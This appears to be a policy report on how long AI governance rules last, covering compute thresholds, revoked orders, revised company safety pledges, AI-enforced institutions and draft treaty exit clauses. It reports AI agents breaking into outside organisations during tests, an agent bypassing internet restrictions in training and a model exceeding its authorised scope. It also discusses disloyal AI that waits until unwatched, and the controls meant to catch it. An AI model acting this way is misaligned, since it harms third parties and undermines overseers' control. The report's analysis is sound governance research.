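Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when nearly all of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to reason at length before replying. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that reinforcement learning and other later stages grew from about 1% of training compute to perhaps 10–20% by 2025. SB 53 counts the compute used in those later stages, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

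A model's training compute is hard to count. One model may generate the data used to train another, and a failed run may restart from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute in each case should count. A model that kept learning after release would have no clear end to its training. Two states could adopt the same threshold but regulate different models because they answered these questions differently.

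A bigger gap is inference compute, the computation used each time a model runs. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to reason. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on certain science and mathematics tests, reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but only the ordinary model would exceed the American threshold.

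*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the American, European and British approaches and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. A user who spends heavily on inference could therefore get dangerous results from a model that was below every threshold at release. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that the consequences depend on where the extra inference happens. If customers do most of it, regulators have to monitor how people use models, but if developers do it in-house as part of training, a broader definition of training compute might be enough.

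Ansari also assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference. Large providers already use the technology behind 15 of them commercially. But these methods are ready only if the provider cooperates, and Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state running its own models. Monitoring inference also means monitoring what people ask, so it raises more serious privacy problems than counting the operations in a training run.

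### Ways to keep a trigger current

The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds by delegated act when necessary. Such an act changes the rule without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. But the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure negotiators agreed on in December 2023. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in December 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10²³ by July 2026. The power to update thresholds does little if officials don't use it, and every change gives companies something to lobby over.

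California's procedure is weaker. Its Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. LawAI warned that lawmakers tend to leave updating mechanisms out of bills unless somebody champions them.

A formula could update the threshold automatically. For instance, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 new models in 2030 would meet that test, compared with 235 in total above 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula would keep a regulator's workload stable, but as the threshold rose, older models that were still dangerous would no longer be covered. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret.

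Another option is to test capabilities directly. The EU already combines tests with its compute threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because it would reward developers for not looking for them. Such capabilities may also emerge during training, before anyone can test for them reliably.

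Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to companies. Their example would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would be accountable for all its frontier work, including its security and its internal use of models. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models.

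They are probably right about the list of leaders, but a spending threshold also becomes less effective as AI development gets more efficient. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a $1 billion project would cost about $37 million three years later, and a company well below the threshold could afford it. A revenue test can miss well-funded developers that have no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will restructure to stay below California's $500 million revenue line or keep their models just under 10²⁶ FLOP.

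Most duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so a very rich company with an efficient model can escape them, and so can a company with an enormous model and no revenue. A law that applied to anyone above either threshold would cover both companies, but it would also cover more companies that pose little danger.

The newest American threshold is based on hardware capacity. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes an export rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. The threshold is the same whether the customer trains models or runs them, which closes the loophole for inference. But as chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the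 threshold. Unless officials raise it, the rule will cover ever smaller data centres.

### Rules that governments withdrew or delayed

Obsolescence had little to do with why some AI rules ended early. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them.

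The change of government explains the timing of the repeal better than foreign competition does. Competition was part of the stated reason. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation, and Trump's replacement order made American dominance in AI its goal. But foreign competition was just as strong under Biden, and his order would probably have survived if his party had kept the presidency. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI rules are brittle when they depend on a cooperative president, and recommends putting them in statutes and giving states, courts and Congress their own means of enforcement.

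The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, had even less effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The licensing framework stayed on the books until the department removed it in November 2026, so a count of regulations in force would have included it for 18 months after the government abandoned it.

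The EU delayed the AI Act's "high-risk" duties but did not repeal them. These duties apply to systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices, and most were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive.

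The missing standards were a real problem because companies can't easily prove compliance without them. A short delay might even make the duties more durable by avoiding a chaotic start. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. However, companies now know that the EU will move a deadline if preparations fall behind, so those that dislike the rules have less reason to prepare for the next one.

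### Promises that companies changed

No outside body enforces a company's own promises unless a law provides for it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

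This change is the clearest case of competitive erosion described here, because the new policy makes restraint depend on the company's position in the race. The repeated prisoner's dilemma would also predict it. If every leading developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause while the race was close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In Anthropic's defence, a pause by one company might have achieved little if less careful rivals had overtaken it.

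OpenAI had added a similar condition to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. ARI has an interest in that conclusion because it campaigns for binding federal rules, but the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are in the companies' own documents.

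OpenAI's corporate structure was an older and more elaborate commitment. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their money; anything above that would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

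Competition was a stated cause here too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter the company published in May 2025 that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not when there were many. OpenAI had also said that investors would not supply the capital it needed unless they received ordinary shares.

OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the business, however. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed ending that control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities. No one had comparable authority to protect the profit cap. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company's promise lasts longer when an outside official can enforce it.

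OpenAI's 2018 charter also contains a promise with no such enforcer. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and so far the promise has not required it to give anything up.

### Restraint that held at a cost

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its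 most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The delay put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident.

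These decisions suggest that competition does not always defeat restraint. OpenAI held back a product, citing safety, while rivals were releasing theirs. But it acted after its systems had attacked another company, when it also had lawsuits, customers and regulators to worry about, and the first pause lasted only two weeks. The episode is stronger evidence that companies react to visible accidents than that they will keep a costly rule through several years without one.

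Anthropic made similar pauses even though it had dropped its general promise to pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests. At both companies, the 2026 pauses depended more on the incidents than on whether a written pledge to pause was in force.

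Anthropic has also kept its limits on military use despite pressure from a government customer. According to Asterisk, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the US Defense Department retaliated and tried to designate it a supply-chain risk. A national law might not have helped, since the same government would have had to enforce it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He asked for outside evaluators and for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of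 AI development*). Neither company falls behind if both keep the promise, but each needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

### How much three years can tell

Three years is long enough to reveal very fragile rules. One executive order ended when the president who signed it left office, and one company's pledge lasted 29 months before the company changed its terms in response to competition. But three years is far too short to identify a rule that would last a century. If ten AI rules each had a 9.5% chance of ending every year, there would still be a 5% chance that all ten survived for three years. With that yearly risk, only about one rule in 20,000 would last 100 years.

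The real cases are also a biased sample, because dramatic reversals and pauses get reported and routine testing does not. The reasons companies give are uncertain evidence too. A company that weakens a rule to save money may blame its rivals, and one that delays a weak product may call the delay a safety measure. To measure competition's effect, researchers would need to compare similar commitments under stronger and weaker competition, and there are not yet enough such commitments to do this.

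It is too early to conclude that statutes last longer than executive orders and company pledges. The EU's compute threshold and SB 53 are both still in force, but SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and nobody has yet made a determined attempt to repeal either.

### The position in December 2026

The United States still has no federal statute that requires developers of advanced AI to manage its risks. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a federal approach that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or the means to shut a system down, but none has passed. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified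 criteria. If so, the administration revoked Biden's reporting rule but now exercises a stronger power without a published rule, and the next administration could drop that power as easily as this one revoked Biden's rule.

States have gone further. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, a requirement like the one California's legislators removed from SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that moderate state bills have become law while the strictest have failed, and that the EU still covers more models and more risks than any state. Barrett's treaty models would predict this pattern, since in them the rules that require the least get the widest agreement.

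Even when a law is secure, much of its effect is undecided. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, lists basic choices that California still has to make, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their published safety plans must be. If increasing returns apply, California's first choices could be hard to reverse.

The greatest threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. Asterisk describes the administration's attempts to override them, partly by making federal infrastructure money depend on a state's AI rules. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, he said the state should revisit it if Congress passed a federal law.

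The elections of November 2026 made such a law more likely, but it would still be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection against the theft of models, could win enough votes to override a veto. A law passed that way would have support in both parties from the start, which Biden's order never had.

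## Feasibility arguments: institutions enforced by AI

Even a law with bipartisan support depends on officials to apply it, and later officials may not share its aims. Some writers think that AI could eventually do this work, which could let institutions last far longer than any in history. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility and doesn't imply that anyone will probably build such an institution.

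### From stored values to a lasting institution

The argument starts with how founders could preserve their intentions. A written constitution records only a small part of what its drafters thought, so later readers have to guess how the drafters would have handled a new problem. The founders of an AI-run institution could instead discuss difficult cases at length with an AGI system and then preserve the whole system. Error-correcting codes would repair small faults in the data, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

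When a new kind of case came up, the institution would load the stored AI system in its original state, give it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. Because the choice of facts could mislead the system, the institution would load several copies, present the evidence to each in a different order and let them compare conclusions. If the ruling depended on the order, the institution would have reason to doubt it.

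Most of the institution's work would need systems that keep learning, and learning might change their goals. The institution would therefore reset each working system to a tested state as often as its job allowed. Where a job required long experience, as research does, copies with less experience would have to approve each new design. Several systems would vote on important decisions, so that any system whose goals had drifted at random would be outvoted. Testers would also put systems through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Some situations are hard to simulate but easy to recognise, and a disloyal system could wait for one before misbehaving. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision whenever such a situation arises.

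The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance that such a disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution run by machines should do better, since it would not need crops and could not catch diseases.

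The remaining threat is human and AI rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could produce as many loyal AI systems as it needed and, in the extreme case, assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year, which is several times the world's average income. Surveillance on that scale would therefore require much cheaper computing. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that computing will become that cheap, but says such surveillance would probably be unnecessary, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, on Earth or in space.

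The argument depends on developers solving the alignment problem, that is, learning to build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals. It also requires the institution to be dominant or to have the agreement of most of the world's economic and military powers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about alignment and drift than about storage and defence. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted internal drift, but admit they cannot identify every possible source. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation, because it would face few new situations.

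### Copies and shared flaws

Suppose an institution keeps its founding system at five sites. Each site has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five sites fail in the same year is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. At that rate, the founding system has a 99.99% chance of lasting a million years. Replacing the lost copies is essential, since without it there is a 10% chance that all five will be gone within a century.

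Voting gives less protection than storage, because three wrong copies out of five are enough to produce a wrong decision. If each copy independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions.

These figures don't hold if the copies share a flaw. Suppose each copy still has a 1% chance of failing each year, but one in every hundred failures comes from a design flaw that affects all the copies at once. The chance that all five fail in the same year is then about 1 in 10,000, a million times higher than before. The institution would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. A hundred copies would do no better than five, because they would all have the same flaw.

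*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that error correction depends on errors being independent. This is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once. Likewise, voting among copies of an AI system removes only drift that is effectively random. The copies share nearly everything, so an argument that persuades one to ignore a rule will probably persuade the rest. For example, the many agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to explain as one faulty copy. Systems from separate developers would share fewer flaws, but they might also disagree more about what the founders meant.

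Nobody could confirm by observation that the shared risk was low enough. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk of no more than one in 1.4 million a year. Being 95% confident that the risk was below that level would take more than four million years without a failure. Simulations could speed up testing, but only for situations that the testers thought of and could reproduce.

### Which causes of decay would disappear

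| Cause of decay | How AGI could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die and their successors disagree | The founding system does not age | People with lawful power to change the rule may use it |
| Officials become disloyal or captured | Aligned systems do the work | Whoever trains or updates the systems could corrupt them |
| Records get lost or distorted | Error correction and distant copies preserve them | People can dispute what an intact rule means |
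| Technology makes the rule obsolete | The founding system applies the rule's purpose to new cases | It may misjudge them, or the rule's aims may conflict |
| Rivals overpower the institution | It cannot do so without dominance or agreement | The whole danger, if strong rivals stay outside |

Removing death and succession might matter less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

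AI could help even more in keeping rules from becoming obsolete. In existing treaties, precise limits become outdated and broad ones lead to disputes. An AI interpreter that all the parties trusted could apply a broad duty, such as not training dangerous models, to techniques they had not foreseen when they signed. However, the parties would have to accept rulings against them, which governments have often refused to do with human judges.

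### Constitutions and treaties with AI enforcers

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more political version of the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In his scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and makes every military and police system obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

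He argues that this could also work between countries, without a dominant power. Two states could sign a treaty and align all their military and police AI systems with it, provided each could verify the other's systems. They would need to understand the internal workings of AI far better than anyone does now.

Such a treaty could solve the commitment problem in Fearon's theory of war. In the two-period example, the rising state could credibly offer its rival at most 0.37 of the later prize. If its own army would refuse to fight over a larger concession, the state could credibly offer 0.5, and both sides would be better off than if they went to war.

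Verification would still be difficult. Inspectors who understood a military system well enough to confirm that it would follow the treaty might also learn how to defeat it, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Each side would also need to know that the other had no hidden systems that did not follow the treaty, and cheating could be worthwhile if those systems took a long time to find.

MacAskill thinks rulers could achieve permanence in stages. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where lock-in means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the one before, would cover more than a million years. If each period had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 17 succeeded would be 42%. If the risk of failure instead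 started at 5% and halved with each period, that chance would be about 90%.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A more modest proposal keeps human institutions and changes the AI agents that work for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes positions, such as government, should obey their superiors only within the law. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders. A government staffed largely by "AI henchmen", agents whose loyalty has no legal limit, would be much more prone to tyranny. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but current models can read laws in ordinary language and could look up changes to them.

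O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law impose duties directly on the agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation because the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

Such agents would follow the law as amended over time. They could therefore protect a rule against officials who quietly ignored it, but not against a legislature that repealed it. This makes the proposal very different from an unchangeable constitution, and probably easier for a democracy to accept.

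*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that work for states. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach, interpret them and consult any rulings by the treaty's arbitration body. It would refuse to act if the risk of a breach was above an agreed level. States could then rely less on intrusive inspections. They could also write longer and more detailed treaties, with conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet.

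Treaties normally bind states, so a capable AI agent could reason that it had no duty to obey a treaty because it was neither a party nor an official of a party. To close this loophole, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty should expressly cover AI agents, and that international law should attribute their actions to the state that deployed them.

The evidence on whether AI can do the legal work is mixed. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore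 not reliably show why it considers an action lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for their scheme.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the scheme is poorly suited to the underlying models, which are probabilistic. An agent that refused 99.9% of the treaty breaches it was about to commit would still commit 1,000 out of every million. A second agent could catch most of these, but only if it did not make the same mistakes.

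Both proposals are at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

### Learning and interpretation

Restoring the original AI system keeps its values from drifting with experience, but a system from 2050 would know nothing about the world of 2350. It would have to learn about that world before it could judge a case, and what it learned might change its values. It may also be impossible to tell whether a surprising ruling applies the founders' values to new facts or replaces those values.

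Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several checks for value drift. In one, a less informed copy of the AI hears a fair summary of the ruling. If it is confident that the ruling breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken, the values have probably drifted. This test needs a high threshold, because a good decision can sound terrible to someone without the background. If the copies still cannot agree, the institution can choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and avoid the question in future. An institution that put preventing drift above everything else could halt philosophical and even technological progress.

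These checks could make rulings more consistent, but consistent rulings can still be wrong. The founders may have had no view on the new case, in which case consultation cannot recover one. Human courts face the same difficulty. For example, people still disagree about whether India's Supreme Court found the "basic structure" doctrine in the constitution or invented it.

### Rivals and tyrants

An institution that stopped learning would soon fall behind a rival that continued, so only a dominant power could choose to stagnate. The solution to alignment proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* also depends on dominance. It allows for slow and expensive methods of checking AI systems, because a dominant institution could prevent anyone from using cheaper, less reliable ones. Two rivals could not prevent this without an agreement. Each would be tempted to test and reset its systems less often than the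 other, and this competition would weaken the enforcers themselves.

MacAskill replies that several powers could coexist indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, the defensive advantage Assadi lists among his conditions. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems, but this is speculative.

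A tyrant could use the same methods. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close AI imitation of himself in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Dictators have had to worry that their soldiers would refuse to shoot, and an army of copies would remove that worry. AI agents that follow the law would offer some protection, but only if the people who controlled their training wanted them to follow it.

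Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that permanently entrenching bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Whether even that much permanence is desirable is a separate question. They also warn that frequently resetting the AI systems could do serious harm if those systems matter morally.

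### The alignment condition in 2026

AI developers have not met the alignment condition. The break-ins of 2026 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that current systems do not reliably stay within their authorised scope, so an AI enforcer installed now would add a new way for a rule to fail. These failures do not refute an argument about what developers could achieve with enough time and money.

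The argument would also leave open what people will do if the condition is met. MacAskill goes further than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman here, and considers it fairly likely that somebody will try to control the long-run future once the technology exists. He notes that rulers throughout history have tried to entrench their power, which is good evidence that some would try again but weaker evidence that they would succeed.

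For now, these methods are better suited to helping human inspectors than to replacing them. An inspectorate could use systems from several developers to check the same training records, and send any disagreement to a person. It could also archive each system it used and test each new version on old cases. If the new version reached a different conclusion, the inspectors could find out whether the law or the system had changed.

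## Draft agreements: permanent rules, time limits and exit clauses

Nobody can yet build a reliable AI enforcer, so any AI agreement that states sign in the next few years will depend on their continued consent. Its clauses on duration, amendment and exit will affect how easily they can withdraw that consent. Few proposals for AI agreements cover these clauses in much detail, but three recent drafts specify them, in very different ways.

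### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, and would need approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

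The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that required 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would require less than 10²² after about four years and two months, and anyone could then train it without approval.

The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave, with 12 months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in nuclear treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, to prove that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it tried to build dangerous AI anyway, the remaining members could take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes.

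Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find. A government determined to leave might well refuse to dismantle its own data centres, so the clause would mainly serve as advance notice of how the other members would respond. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing the chips' licences. These would not depend on the departing government's cooperation, but they would also let members threaten to switch off each other's chips in unrelated disputes.

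The draft treaty has no fixed term because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A five-year pause might be too short, whereas leaders could end an open-ended one early. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include several years of success in solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods work. However, any amendment would need the unanimous agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a formal end to the halt even after the danger had passed.

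### A five-year term

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar compute limit but recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit safely. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

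Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. He based his draft agreement on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke's agreement would impose its limits immediately and leave the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

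He judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to game it
- sovereignty: whether states keep a plausible way out if they change their minds
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the condition is met
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked before

The order comes from a judgement about what governments would want. Finke assumes that states negotiating such a treaty would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when fear led them to accept inspections that they might otherwise have refused. They would therefore care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. They would also expect large economic gains from AI, so they would not want the limit to outlast the danger. Both assumptions favour accuracy. His ratings for four of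 the options are:

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke's proposal includes a five-year time limit, even though fixed time limits do badly on the criterion he ranks first. He wants the restrictions to be relaxed on the basis of progress in safety, but nobody can yet specify how much progress would be enough, and the five years are meant to allow time to work that out. If the members still disagree at the end, the date will determine when the restrictions are relaxed, regardless of progress in safety.

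### Four months or twelve

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free to respond before it is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider overtook them.

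Finke's notice period protects members that want to leave, while MIRI's protects the remaining members by giving them time to check that the leaver has given up its chips. A notice period of a single length can't serve both purposes well.

The four-month notice period also depends on where the limit is set. Finke assumes a limit high enough that an outsider would need one of today's large data centres to reach it. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could complete a run of that size in 23 days. A cluster that small would probably take much less than four months to set up, so Finke's reasoning would imply a shorter notice period.

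Long waiting periods can help an agreement survive a change of government. The Paris Agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on the day after he lost the 2020 election, and his successor soon reversed it. A similar clause in an AI agreement would have to work even as the benefits of leaving changed much faster.

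### Intelsat and the provisional AGI project

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under terms that its members had agreed to replace. The United States led in the technology and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use of the network, and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It still needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members to make important decisions.

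Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The members began negotiating permanent terms that year, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and ended management of the network by Comsat, an American company.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) argues that provisional terms let Intelsat start quickly. The Europeans accepted American control for a few years because they expected to have more bargaining power later. The Americans cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and were willing to give up influence afterwards. An AGI project might have to start just as quickly.

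Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this idea into a draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would found a project to build AGI, and members would need the project's permission to train other models above 10²⁷ FLOP. The terms would be provisional until 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, including amendments, would need two-thirds.

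The terms are provisional because the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to act as a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that people will design such a government much better after more thought and with the help of AGI. It favours fixed votes over votes based on population because a country might be able to increase its population very quickly after AGI, for instance with digital citizens, and so gain control. It favours weighted votes because equal ones would give small countries far more power per person and put off the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate, as happened with permanent seats on the Security Council.

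Small details in the voting rules could defeat the restraint on the United States. Other countries and companies could buy 23% of the shares, but shares held by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23% and non-voting shares were left out of the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to amend the treaty alone. The proposal's summary includes a condition that would prevent this, the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits it.

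### What became of Intelsat

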